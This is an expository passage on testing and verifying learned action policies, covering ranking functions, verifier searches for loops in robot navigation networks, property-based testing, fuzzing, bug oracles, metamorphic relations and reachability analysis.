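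For a deterministic policy, computing both sets takes time roughly proportional to the number of states. That is quick for 98 cells, but 40 yes-or-no variables give about a trillion possible states. *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* (2016) proves that deciding whether every run from every start state reaches the goal is in PSPACE, which means the memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem's description, though the time may grow exponentially.

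### Ranking functions

A tester can avoid listing the states by finding a ranking function. This is a function $r$ that gives each state a whole number, 0 or higher, and falls with every step:

$$r(f_\pi(s))\le r(s)-1\quad\text{for every non-goal state } s \text{ the policy can reach}$$

Here $f_\pi(s)$ is again the state after $s$, and the tester must also check that it exists. A run from $s$ then reaches the goal in at most $r(s)$ steps, because $r$ is a whole number that falls at each step and can't go below 0. Conversely, if a policy always succeeds, the number of steps left to the goal is a ranking function. For each state, this number equals the round in which the state enters the backward set.

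Ranking functions are used to prove that a policy reaches the goal, just as inductive invariants are used to prove that it stays safe. Both are certificates, because checking single steps proves something about whole runs. A tester who doesn't know exactly which states are reachable can combine the two by checking the ranking function on an inductive invariant that contains all the reachable states.

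The obvious candidate on the grid is the distance to the goal, $r(x,y)=(10-x)+(10-y)$. It falls by 1 wherever the arrow points up or right. It falls from 18 to 17 on the move from (1,1) to (2,1), but rises to 18 on the move back. The check therefore fails only at (2,1), and a tester who looks there will find the cycle.

A policy can fail the check without having a cycle. If a robot has to walk around a wall, its straight-line distance to the goal may rise before it arrives. The tester then needs a different ranking function, such as the length of the remaining route around the wall.

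### Randomness and memory

Suppose the policy in the two-state example chooses $b$ with probability 0.01 on each step and $a$ otherwise. It reaches the goal with probability 1, after 100 steps on average. The endless run is still possible but has probability 0, so the policy violates "every run reaches the goal" and satisfies "a run reaches the goal with probability 1". With a limit of 100 steps, 37% of runs would still fail to reach the goal.

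*Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) uses an intermediate requirement for environments in which an action can have several outcomes: every fair run must end in the goal. A run is unfair if it keeps returning to a state but avoids one of the possible outcomes there forever. The backward set is stricter because it requires every successor to be in the set already. On the slippery floor, it would exclude a cell at the left wall because the robot can slip into the wall and stay in place, even if the robot is almost certain to leave the cell eventually.

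If a policy has memory, the relevant state is the pair of the environment's state and the memory's contents, and a loop must repeat both. In the two-state example, a policy that chooses $a$ on its first step and $b$ on its second always succeeds. The theorem still applies to the pairs if there are finitely many, but with $M$ possible memory contents, a successful run can take up to $N\times M$ steps. If an agent's memory grows with every step, as in a language model that reads its whole history, no pair ever repeats, so loops need another definition.

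Researchers use both remedies. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) tested neural planning policies in a random mode, which can eventually escape cycles, and in a deterministic mode, which can't on its own. In the deterministic mode, the program therefore kept a list of visited states and didn't let the policy return to them. A policy's success with this list doesn't show that the network alone avoids cycles.

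Ameloot and Van den Bussche use randomness and memory only during training. Their agent follows its policy and remembers which states it has visited in the current run. When it returns to one of them, it picks a random action and stores it as the policy's new action for that state. In the two-state example, the agent goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and back, and then starts picking actions at random. Once it picks $b$ in either state, it reaches the goal, and the stored policy then works from both states because action $a$ in the other state leads to the state with $b$.

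They proved that this simple method eventually settles on a policy without cycles if some policy is guaranteed to reach the reward from every state and the random choices are fair. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. The method also isn't designed to find short routes.

### A search for loops in 780 navigation policies

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) searched for such cycles in neural policies that steer a robot. Their robot, a small wheeled Turtlebot, had to reach a target without a map. Seven laser sensors, 30 degrees apart, measured the distance to the nearest obstacle up to one metre away. The robot's neural network received these readings and the target's direction and distance, and chose between moving 5 centimetres forward, turning 30 degrees left and turning 30 degrees right. The network was tiny, with two hidden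 layers of 16 neurons.

The reward for each step was three times the progress towards the target, minus 0.001. The robot also received 1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. The researchers trained 260 policies with each of three algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept only policies that succeeded in at least 96% of training runs. Each algorithm had 52 random seeds, with five policies from different stages of training for each seed.

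They checked six properties with Marabou, a program that searches a given range of inputs to a neural network and either finds one that breaks the property or proves that there is none. Three of the properties concerned collisions. They required that the robot not move forward when an obstacle was less than 18.5 centimetres away, straight ahead or slightly to one side, and the robot had room to turn.

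The other three concerned loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever. The researchers looked for these because they couldn't express "reaches the target" without a map. In an alternating loop, the robot keeps turning right and then left. In a full circle, it makes twelve turns in the same direction and ends up facing the way it started. The network is deterministic and the obstacles don't move, so a robot that returns to an earlier position and direction will repeat the same turns forever.

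Finding these loops with Marabou required checking several consecutive decisions together, with sensor readings that were consistent from one step to the next. The researchers simplified this by making the turning angle equal to the angle between sensors. If the readings are $l_1,\ldots,l_7$ and the robot turns right, the next readings are $l_2,\ldots,l_8$, so six readings shift by one place and only $l_8$ is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and the direction to it changes by a twelfth of a circle. An alternating loop requires two linked copies of the network, one that chooses right and one that chooses left, while a full circle requires twelve copies.

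The table shows how many of the 260 policies for each algorithm Marabou found a violation in. The numbers in brackets count the policies for which it gave no answer, almost always because it reached the 12-hour time limit.

| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision on the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision on the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
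| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Full circle to the left | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| Full circle to the right | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

Of the 780 policies, 778 violated at least one property, and 752 violated at least one of the collision properties. Both policies that passed were trained with PPO. One was much more cautious. It never moved forward when an obstacle straight ahead was closer than 88 centimetres, while the other would move forward with an obstacle slightly over 42 centimetres away.

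No algorithm was best on every measure. PPO had the fewest collisions, but its policies were more prone to alternating loops than those from Reinforce. Almost all the full circles that Marabou found in Reinforce policies were to the right. Amir and colleagues report full circles in 44.8% of completed checks for DDQN, 30.7% for Reinforce and 12.4% for PPO. If incomplete checks are included, the share with a violation could be anywhere from 22% to 73% for DDQN, for which more than half of the checks were incomplete, and from 11% to 24% for PPO.

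With more training, a policy sometimes lost a full-circle property that an earlier version from the same seed had. The researchers found 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO.

They also tried a faster search that starts from one input and changes it step by step towards a violation. The search found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations, missing a third of them, and it can't prove that a property holds.

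The researchers also ran policies on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that it collided and got caught in loops as the verifier had predicted. The physical test matters because real sensors are noisy, and small changes in the readings can break a loop. In one simulated case, adding an obstacle to the robot's left freed it from a loop, and it reached the target.

### Would the robot ever see those readings?

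One could object that Marabou checks every combination of readings within the stated ranges, including some that the robot may never encounter. Amir and colleagues reply that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles, and therefore any readings.

How good this reply is depends, again, on which start states are in scope. It is good for a robot that people will use in unknown places, because seven thin posts at the right distances can produce almost any set of seven readings, so few of the counterexamples are physically impossible. It is weaker for a robot that will only work in one warehouse, where the walls and shelves determine which readings can occur, and a counterexample matters only if it matches a place where the robot could be.

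Even with the broad scope, the count of 778 doesn't measure how often the policies fail. A success rate of 96% allows one failure in 25 runs, so it is unsurprising that most policies had some failing case. The verifier was useful because it produced the exact readings that cause a failure and could tell apart policies that had looked equally good in training.

The checks may also have been too lenient. A bad action counted as a violation only if it beat the alternatives by a clear margin, so even the two policies that passed may collide or loop when the choice is closer. The loop properties cover only turning on the spot, so a robot that drives around the same block of shelves forever would pass all three.

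Some of the loops, however, may come from making the policies deterministic. Reinforce and PPO train stochastic policies, but Amir and colleagues always took the most probable action during the checks. The original policy might have escaped an alternating loop after a few turns. The loop queries also required that the robot wasn't blocked on all sides, but this doesn't guarantee that a route to the target exists.

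For tasks with a known model and continuous states, such as the MountainCar control problem, reachability analysis can sometimes prove that a policy reaches the goal, instead of only ruling out certain cycles.

### Policies for problems of any size

Research on planning has made the most progress on the widest scope, in which one policy must solve every instance of a problem. A tester can't run all the instances because there are infinitely many, but a ranking function can cover them if its definition doesn't depend on instance size.

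Bonet and Geffner give an example from Blocksworld, a classic problem in which a robot hand rearranges towers of blocks. The task is to clear everything off one target block. Let $n$ be the number of blocks above the target, and let $H$ be 1 if the hand is holding a block and 0 otherwise. The policy has two rules:

- If the hand is empty and $n>0$, pick up a block from above the target. $H$ becomes 1 and $n$ falls.
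- If the hand is holding a block, put it down somewhere that isn't above the target. $H$ becomes 0 and $n$ stays the same.

The function $2n+H$ falls with every step. When the hand picks up a block, $2n$ falls by at least 2 and $H$ rises by 1. When it puts one down, $H$ falls by 1 and $n$ doesn't change. With five blocks above the target, the policy therefore takes at most ten steps, and the same argument works for five thousand blocks. If the second rule allowed $n$ to change, the hand could pick up a block and put it back on the same tower forever.

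This argument depends only on how the rules change $n$ and $H$, not on what they mean. Bonet and Geffner call a policy structurally terminating if an argument of this kind shows that it terminates. An older algorithm called Sieve can check this property, but in the worst case its running time doubles with each additional quantity. Bonet and Geffner's own test is faster but slightly weaker, because it rejects some policies that do terminate. They build it into the learning process so that every learned policy passes. This let them learn from training problems with millions of states, while earlier methods of this kind could handle only hundreds.

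Termination rules out cycles in every instance, but a terminating policy can still get stuck before reaching the goal. The learner must therefore also check that the policy always has a next step and never enters a dead end. It checks this on the training instances, and proving it for all instances takes a separate argument.

In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the rules. A program checks that each proposed policy is structurally terminating and solves the training tasks. A second language-model agent looks for tasks on which the policy fails, and the first model then revises the policy. In most domains, the first proposal was good enough.

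Their policies have a small memory: a mode that determines which rules apply, and registers that hold objects. The termination check tracks the mode but not the contents of the registers, and it assumes that loading an object into a register may change any quantity that depends on that register. The policies can also mark some decisions as choices, where a search program tries the options in turn and backtracks when one fails. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, needs such choices because a legal push can leave a box permanently in the wrong place.

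The researchers proved that none of the learned policies can run forever, whatever the size of the task. The policies solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks (90%), more than any of the three planning programs in the comparison. The 181 failures must therefore have had other causes, such as dead ends or running out of time.

The termination guarantee also limits which problems these policies can solve. Drexler and colleagues proved that the length of every run is at most polynomial in the number of objects. Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, takes at least $2^d-1$ moves with $d$ discs, which grows faster than any polynomial. So no structurally terminating policy of this kind can solve it for every number of discs, although the puzzle has a simple solution that never enters a cycle.

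## Property-based testing: generating cases and judging them

In most software tests, a programmer picks an input, works out the right output and checks that the program produces it. In property-based testing, the programmer instead writes a property that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs and checks the property on each. For a sorting function, the property might be that the output is in ascending order and contains the same items as the input. Claessen and Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for Haskell programs that tries 100 random inputs by default.

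The generator produces the inputs, and the oracle determines whether a test passed. Later versions of QuickCheck also shrink a failing input, replacing it with simpler ones for as long as the test still fails. A programmer can learn little from a list of 40 random numbers that breaks a sorting function, but may see the mistake at once in a list of two.

Qualitative invariants suit property-based testing because they are already statements about every run. The generated input is a start state, or a description of how the agent gets to one, and the temporal-logic formula is the oracle.

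### A test for the grid robot

Suppose the owner always puts the grid robot down in (4,1), but passers-by may push it before it sets off. Each push moves it one cell up, down, left or right, except that a push into the outer wall does nothing. The property is that the robot still reaches the goal after any five pushes. The arrows are the same as before, so the robot goes back and forth forever if it starts in (1,1) or (2,1).

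```
test(n):
    repeat n times:
        pushes = five random moves
        if fails(pushes):
            return shrink(pushes)
    return "no counterexample found"

fails(pushes):
    start = the cell to which the pushes lead from (4,1)
    run = the policy's run from start, at most 98 steps
    return true if "eventually goal" is false on run

shrink(pushes):
    for each push in pushes:
        shorter = pushes without that push
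        if fails(shorter):
            return shrink(shorter)
    return pushes
```

The 98-step limit does not weaken the test, because a robot still on its way at that point is in a cycle.

Suppose the generator produces "left, up, left, down, down". These pushes take the robot to (2,1), and the test fails. The program then tries leaving out one push at a time. Without the first "left", the robot ends up in (3,1) and reaches the goal, so that push stays. Without "up", it still ends up in (2,1), and neither "down" makes a difference. What remains is "left, left", the shortest sequence of pushes that traps the robot. (In general, deleting one item at a time can stop at a failing case that is not the shortest.)

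Of the 1,024 possible sequences of five pushes, 81 end in one of the two bad cells. About one in 3,800 batches of 100 random sequences misses the problem, compared with 13% of batches of 100 random start cells. The push-based generator does better here because the bad cells happen to be close to (4,1). Five pushes could never reach a cycle in the top left corner, which is 12 moves away.

### Testing the program that does the learning

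A policy may fail such a test even when the training program has no bugs, perhaps because training stopped too early. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz et al., 2023) applies property-based testing to the learning programs themselves. For example, a test could require that a simple table-based learner change only the table entry for the state and action it has just tried.

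To measure how good their tests were, they inserted mistakes into the programs. For three-quarters of the agents, the tests caught 90% of these mistakes. General tests, which need no extra work for a new problem, caught almost half of all the mistakes. But a correct learning program can still produce a policy with a cycle, so the policy needs its own tests.

### How many runs to make

If the environment is random, one run from a start state doesn't settle much. Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, calculate how often to repeat a test. The tester chooses the highest acceptable probability of failure, $p$, and the acceptable chance of overlooking a policy that fails that often, $\epsilon$. The tool finds the smallest number of runs $k$ for which

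$$(1-p)^k+p^k<\epsilon$$

The formula comes from the coupon collector's problem of finding how many random draws it takes to see every kind of item at least once. Here the two kinds are passing and failing runs. When $p$ is small, $p^k$ is negligible, and the rest of the formula is the calculation behind the rule of three. With $\epsilon$ at 5%, the tool makes 299 runs for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%.

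Christensen and colleagues tried this on agents for Frozen Lake, with a floor so slippery that the agent moves as intended only a third of the time, and for a task that requires walking along a cliff. They estimated each policy's true failure rate from 100,000 runs, then repeated the whole test 100 times.

| Environment | Requirement | Limit | Estimated failure rate | Tests that found a failure |
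|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 by 4 | Never fall into a hole | 1% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Frozen Lake, 4 by 4 | Finish within 100 steps | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Frozen Lake, 7 by 7 | Never fall into a hole | 1% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Frozen Lake, 7 by 7 | Finish within 200 steps | 0.1% | 6.0% | 100% |
| Cliff walking | No fall within 30 steps | 0.1% | 0.7% | 100% |

The Frozen Lake agents had learned to avoid the holes but sometimes wandered for too long, which testing only the safety property would not have revealed.

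The test is stricter than its stated limit suggests, because a single failing run is enough to fail it. A policy that falls into a hole in 0.5% of runs meets a limit of 1%, but it would fail a test of 299 runs 78% of the time. A failed test therefore refutes "never", but not "in at most 1% of runs". To find out whether a policy meets the limit, the tester has to estimate the failure rate, which takes more runs. By the inequality that Christensen and colleagues cite, an estimate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs. (They print a figure of more than 70,000, which does not follow from it.)

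### Asking the policy only where its choice matters

A tester who has a model of the environment can sometimes prove a safety property by checking the policy's action in only a few states. On the grid, only two moves lead into the pit: right from (9,1) and down from (10,2). If the arrows in these two cells both point up, the robot stays out of the pit from all 98 start cells, whatever the other 96 arrows are.

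Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, turned this idea into a general algorithm. For every state, it calculates the highest and the lowest probability of staying safe over all policies that agree with the answers so far. If even the lowest probability meets the requirement, the policy is safe from that state, and if even the highest falls short, the policy fails from there. The algorithm then ranks the states by importance:

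$$\text{rank}(s)=\max_{a,a'}\left(e_{\text{opt}}(s,a)-e_{\text{opt}}(s,a')\right)$$

Here $e_{\text{opt}}(s,a)$ is the highest probability of staying safe after action $a$ in state $s$. A state ranks high if one action there keeps the agent safe and another leaves it little chance of staying safe. The algorithm looks up the policy's action in the highest-ranked states, removes the other actions in those states from the model and recalculates the ranks. At the start, the two grid cells next to the pit have rank 1 and the rest have rank 0.

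In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small room containing lava surrounded by slippery tiles. With 49 cells and four directions the agent could face, there were 196 states. The algorithm classified all of them after 33 queries, 145 as safe and 51 as failing. Querying states in random order took almost all 196. This agent had always started in the same place during training. A second agent, trained from starting points all over the room, was safe from every state where safety was possible.

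In another experiment, the algorithm used a model with 25,517 states to check drone controllers that other researchers had designed to be safe. In the two noisiest settings, it found 15 and 775 states from which a controller was less safe than required, even though a better choice existed.

These results are proven only for the model. For large problems, Pranger and colleagues give a faster version that groups similar states, tests a fifth of each group and applies the result to the rest. On a skiing game with 2.2 million states, this cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. The faster version loses the guarantee, because a group can contain an untested dangerous state.

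The ranking would not help find the grid robot's cycle. In (1,1) and (2,1), the robot can still reach the goal after any move, so no single choice there looks important.

### Fuzzing, and an attempt to replicate it

Without a model, testers have to search for failures by running the policy. They can choose promising start states using boundary states or learned predictors of failure, as described earlier, or by fuzzing. A fuzzer keeps a pool of test cases, makes small random changes to them and adds the changed versions that look promising to the pool.

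In MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, the cases are start states. The fuzzer favours states where a slight change has a large effect on the return. It changes one of these states, runs the policy from the new state, and records any failure. If the policy doesn't fail, the fuzzer adds the new state to the pool when the return fell or the run went through an unusual sequence of states. It measures how unusual a sequence is using two statistical models of all the runs so far. Pang and colleagues reported that the fuzzer found more failures when it looked for unusual sequences than when it didn't.

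Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, could not confirm that. They first found several mistakes in the original code. In one task, the pool stored the final states of runs instead of their initial states. In another, a fifth of the random changes had no effect. After they corrected these mistakes, the fuzzer found more failures without novelty guidance than with it in three of the four original tasks.

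They then rewrote both fuzzers from scratch and compared them with random testing on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per method. Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of them, so the basic idea replicated. But the simple fuzzer always found at least as many failures as the full version, including 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 33% more in a driving simulator. On every task except driving, the full version spent more time measuring novelty than running the policy. Trying 20 other combinations of settings didn't give the full version an advantage.

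The exception to the fuzzers' success was a lunar lander that crashed or flew out of view from about 0.5% of start states. Neither fuzzer found more of these failures than random testing did. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested 4 million evenly spaced start states and found that the failures were clustered. Clustering should help a fuzzer, since a small change to one failing state often leads to another, and the study doesn't establish why it didn't help here.

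Counting failures also has a weakness as a measure, because a developer may learn more from a few different failures than from hundreds of versions of the same one. In the driving simulator and in a navigation task, the fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters of failures, while random testing found fewer but more varied ones.

### Tests that work for more than one policy

A fuzzer searches for the weaknesses of one policy, so its tests may be useless for another. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) select tests using a group of policies. They keep a test only if at least one policy passes it, and prefer tests that most of the policies fail. To keep the tests varied, they sort them into categories by how the policies behave and keep only the hardest test in each.

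Betten and colleagues tried this on simplified versions of four Atari games, where a policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps. MDPFuzz supplied the candidate tests. They used 15 policies to select tests, then ran those tests on 20 other policies of similar strength. For comparison, they also selected tests that a single policy had failed. In *Breakout*, only 24% of the other policies failed these, so the tests mostly revealed one policy's peculiarities. Selecting tests with the group raised the average failure rate by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game.

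In *Seaquest*, 89% of the candidate tests met the requirement that some policy pass them, but in *Space Invaders* only 38% did. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest were impossible for any policy. If so, many of the "failures" a fuzzer reports may not be evidence of a flaw in the policy.

### When a failure is a bug

Steinmetz and colleagues make this distinction part of the definition of a bug. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be 1 if policy $\pi$ reaches the goal from state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and let $V^*(s)$ be the best value that any policy achieves from $s$. The state is a bug in the policy if

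$$V^\pi(s)\neq V^*(s)$$

With this $V$, a bug is an avoidable failure, as before. The definition also works for other requirements if $V$ measures something else, such as a run's cost or whether the run satisfies a temporal-logic formula.

With this definition, the oracle needs some information about $V^*$, which can be hard to get. For example, suppose a policy never reaches the goal from any state. A state is then a bug exactly when some sequence of actions leads from it to the goal, so a procedure that could recognise every bug could also decide whether any given planning problem has a solution. People train policies largely for problems where planning is too slow, so a complete oracle would often be too slow as well.

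Planning researchers have many quick methods for calculating optimistic bounds, such as "the goal is at least 12 steps away", but these bounds can't confirm a bug on their own. If the policy takes 20 steps, it may still have found the shortest route, so the bound doesn't prove that it did badly. The bound would only prove that the policy did well, if it took exactly 12 steps. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that, in general, bounds can confirm a bug only by way of an actual solution that is better than the policy's. Comparing the state with a second state doesn't help if the tester has only such bounds for both.

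They therefore use partial oracles, which recognise some bugs and never report a false one. One such oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the policy continue. If the policy reaches the goal from any of the resulting states, the original state was solvable. On the grid, this oracle identifies (1,1) as a bug because the policy succeeds from (1,2), one step up.

Another oracle applies when every action can be undone. The agent can then always return to a state from which the policy is known to succeed, so every failure is a bug.

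### Bugs near problems that a policy solves

Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural policies for ten standard planning domains, starting from problems that each policy solved. Their generator took random walks of up to five steps from states already in its pool. An optional bias made the walks favour actions leading to states from which the policy needed a long time to reach the goal. The table gives results for five of the domains.

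| Domain | Benchmark problems solved | Bugs among generated states, no bias | Bugs among generated states, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanalyzer (moving plants through a greenhouse) | 50 of 50 | 4.0% | 28.5% |
| Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) | 35 of 35 | 0% | 0% |
| Blocksworld | 24 of 30 | 8.5% | 64.4% |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 24 of 60 | 17.7% | 50.9% |
| VisitAll (visiting every cell of a grid) | 21 of 79 | 79.9% | 86.9% |

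The Scanalyzer and Gripper policies both had perfect benchmark scores, but random walks of a few steps exposed failures in only one of them. The benchmark therefore could not distinguish a policy that had learned the task from one that had learned the usual starting positions.

With the bias, the generator favored cases likely to expose bugs, so the resulting percentages are not ordinary failure rates. In one domain, a variant of Blocksworld, the bias instead lowered the share of bugs from 5.9% to 1.1%.

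Steinmetz and colleagues also tried a novelty filter, which admits a state to the pool only if it contains a combination of two facts that no earlier state had. The filter barely changed the share of bugs, in line with the MDPFuzz replication. But it usually increased the number of separate regions of the state space containing bugs, from 1.1 to 5.7 per problem in Transport. Guidance towards novelty may therefore help find more varied failures, even if it doesn't produce more of them.

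The two-action oracle identified 98% of the Transport policy's failures as bugs, but only 65% in Blocksworld and 20% in VisitAll, where it missed four out of five bugs.

### Judging a run by comparing it with another

Metamorphic testing is a way to judge outputs without knowing the right answer. The tester states how two outputs should be related when their inputs are related in a certain way. The symmetry requirement for a pole-balancing policy, given earlier as an example of a hyperproperty, is such a relation.

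In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) test a policy on pairs of states, one easier than the other. If the policy solves the harder state but fails from the easier one, the easier state is a bug, because the policy's success proves that the harder state is solvable and the easier one must then be solvable too. This oracle needs only two runs and no planner. Eniser and colleagues wrote the rules for what counts as easier by hand for three simple games in which the agent avoids obstacles.

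Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derive these rules automatically from the description of a planning problem. Let $h^*(s)$ be the cost of the cheapest solution from $s$. Their program calculates a function $D$ with

$$D(s,t)\le h^*(s)-h^*(t)$$

for every solvable state $s$. If $D(s,t)=3$, then $t$ is at least 3 cheaper to solve than $s$, and if $D(s,t)=-1$, it is at most 1 more expensive. The program gets $D$ by splitting the problem's variables into small groups, comparing the states within each group and adding up the results. This takes time polynomial in the size of the groups, and the program has to do it only once per problem.

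Let $c_\pi(s)$ be the cost of the policy's own solution, or infinity if it fails. If the policy solves $s$, then

$$h^*(t)\le h^*(s)-D(s,t)\le c_\pi(s)-D(s,t)$$

Some solution from $t$ is guaranteed to cost no more than the right-hand side. If the policy's cost from $t$ is higher, $t$ is a bug. On the grid, with a cost of 1 per step, let $s$ be (1,2) and $t$ be (1,1). The robot can move from $t$ to $s$ in one step, so $D(s,t)=-1$ is a valid choice. The policy takes 17 steps from (1,2), so some route from (1,1) takes at most 18. The policy never arrives from (1,1), so (1,1) is a bug.

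One version of the oracle stores the best known cost for every state it has tested. Each new run can lower that stored cost for related states, so a state that passed earlier may later be identified as a bug. These oracles found bugs much faster than oracles that search for better solutions, and combining both kinds almost always worked best.

Another way to find bugs is to compare the finished policy with versions saved during its training, as Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) do in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*. If an older version does better from some state, that state is a bug in the finished policy. The older version doesn't have to reach the goal itself. Suppose an early version of the grid robot's policy drives up from (1,1) to the top left corner and stays there. The finished policy would reach the goal from that corner, so the two together prove that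 (1,1) is solvable. The oracle can switch between versions any number of times.

On its own, this oracle was competitive with the best existing ones, and adding it to them gave the best results in the evaluation. It can't expose a mistake if no combination of the saved versions escapes it.

### What a passed suite shows

The meaning of a test run without failures depends on how the cases were generated. If a generator draws them independently from a fixed distribution, the rule of three applies. For example, if 100 random sequences of pushes produce no failures, then probably at most about 3% of such sequences trap the robot, regardless of what happens in other parts of the grid.

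The rule doesn't apply to a fuzzer's tests, because each case depends on the results of earlier ones. If the fuzzer finds no failures, that means only that this search found none within this budget. The search can also be no better than random testing without the tester noticing, as happened with the lunar lander.

Passing a test suite that covers every case proves the property within the suite's scope. On the grid, running all 1,024 sequences of pushes would provide this proof. Pranger and colleagues' algorithm provides it with fewer queries when the model is correct.

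A policy may have failed many tests even if a partial oracle confirms none of the failures as bugs, so a tester should report unconfirmed failures separately from passes.

A test suite loses some of its value once developers use it to train or select policies. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds the bugs found in testing to the start states used in training. *On Picking Good Policies* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues) uses tests to choose among the policies that training produces. Both uses are sensible, but the chosen policy then needs new tests, since it may pass the old ones only because it was trained or selected using them.

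### When "easier" is a matter of judgement

In classical planning, a program can prove that one state is at least as easy as another, but in most other environments the tester has to rely on intuition. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source tool that adds tests to standard simulators by intercepting two functions, the ones that start a run and carry out a step. They used it to test a policy that balances a pole on a cart, assuming that a pole closer to upright is easier to balance. They found over 100 cases in which the policy coped with a greater lean but failed with a smaller one.

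The assumption is reasonable if the pole starts at rest. But if the pole is already swinging towards upright, a smaller lean gives the policy less time to react before the pole falls the other way. Some of these cases could therefore be harder than the original, and failing them would not prove that the policy has a bug.

Symmetry is often a safer assumption. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel et al., 2025) extracts simple rules from a policy's behaviour and extends them by symmetry. A later talk, *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, 2026), gives the example of a policy that goes south when there is food to the south. By symmetry, it should also go east for food in the east and west for food in the west. The method then forces the policy to follow the extended rules. If its return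 improves, the policy had failed to learn them. The method found weaknesses in all eleven environments (six versions of *Pac-Man* and five driving tasks). But because it judges policies by average return, it can miss a broken rule that rarely matters.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, tested robot arms controlled by neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The usual oracle for such a robot checks the final state, for instance whether it is holding the apple. Valle and colleagues wanted to judge the movement as well, and used five relations:

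- If a synonym replaces the verb in the instruction, the arm should follow the same path.
- If someone adds an object away from the target, the path should stay the same.
- If the light gets slightly brighter or darker, the path should stay the same.
- If the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple", the path should change.
- If the target moves, the path should shift by a similar distance.

They took 1,864 simulated runs in which the robot completed its task and made five variants of each, for a total of 9,320. The runs covered five networks, two robots and four tasks. To compare two paths, they measured roughly the largest gap between them when both are followed from beginning to end. The table shows how many variants each oracle flagged at three thresholds for how large a gap counts as a real difference.

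| Gap | Goal check only | Relation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 metres | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 metres | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 metres | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

(The paper prints 8,882 instead of 882, but only 882 fits its total.)

The relations flagged 77%, 48% and 25% of the variants at the three settings. These shares are a poor measure of how good the robots are, because Valle and colleagues chose settings near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the gaps in a preliminary analysis. About 80%, 50% and 20% of any robot's gaps would exceed settings chosen this way. The goal check doesn't depend on the settings, and the robot failed it in 4,295 variants (46%), although it had succeeded in every original run.

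The oracles tended to find different kinds of failure. Two experts watched videos of 192 failures and described what had gone wrong. The goal check mostly caught unfinished tasks and actions in the wrong order. The relations caught more collisions, unsteady movements and unnecessary detours, which a goal check accepts as long as the apple ends up in the gripper. The added object was 10 centimetres from the target and had nothing to do with the instruction. Even at the most lenient setting, the relation about this object was the one robots broke most often in 14 of the 20 combinations of network and task.

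## Reachability analysis: computing every state a policy can enter

No test suite can try every start state of a robot that moves continuously. Reachability analysis can cover them all because it calculates with sets of states instead of single states. It extends the forward set from the grid example, usually called the reachable set, to infinitely many states. If the reachable set contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe from every start state.

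Programs can rarely compute the exact set of reachable states for a neural policy. They usually compute an over-approximation, a larger set with a simpler shape that contains every reachable state. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe. If it does contain one, the policy may be unsafe, or the result may be a false alarm because the policy never enters that state.

### One decision and the closed loop

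Much research on verifying neural networks checks single decisions without checking which states they lead to. A common example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid other aircraft. One much-studied requirement is that the system must order a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

The aircraft can still collide when the network meets this requirement, because the turn may come too late or the network may command a different one a second later. To rule out collisions, the program has to check the closed loop, in which the network's command changes the aircraft's position and the new position becomes part of the network's next input. Many methods for doing this use a single-decision check at every step.

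### Checking one decision

Marabou, the program that found loops in the Turtlebot policies, checks whether a network $f$ maps any input in a set $X$ into a set $Y$ of bad outputs.

Satisfiability solving treats the network as a system of constraints. Most of the networks in this research consist of weighted sums and the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Each ReLU is either active, with output $z$, or inactive, with output 0. Once the solver assumes a case for every ReLU, the network is linear, and standard methods quickly determine whether a bad input exists under those assumptions. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Solvers can often eliminate huge numbers of combinations at once, but no known method is fast on every network.

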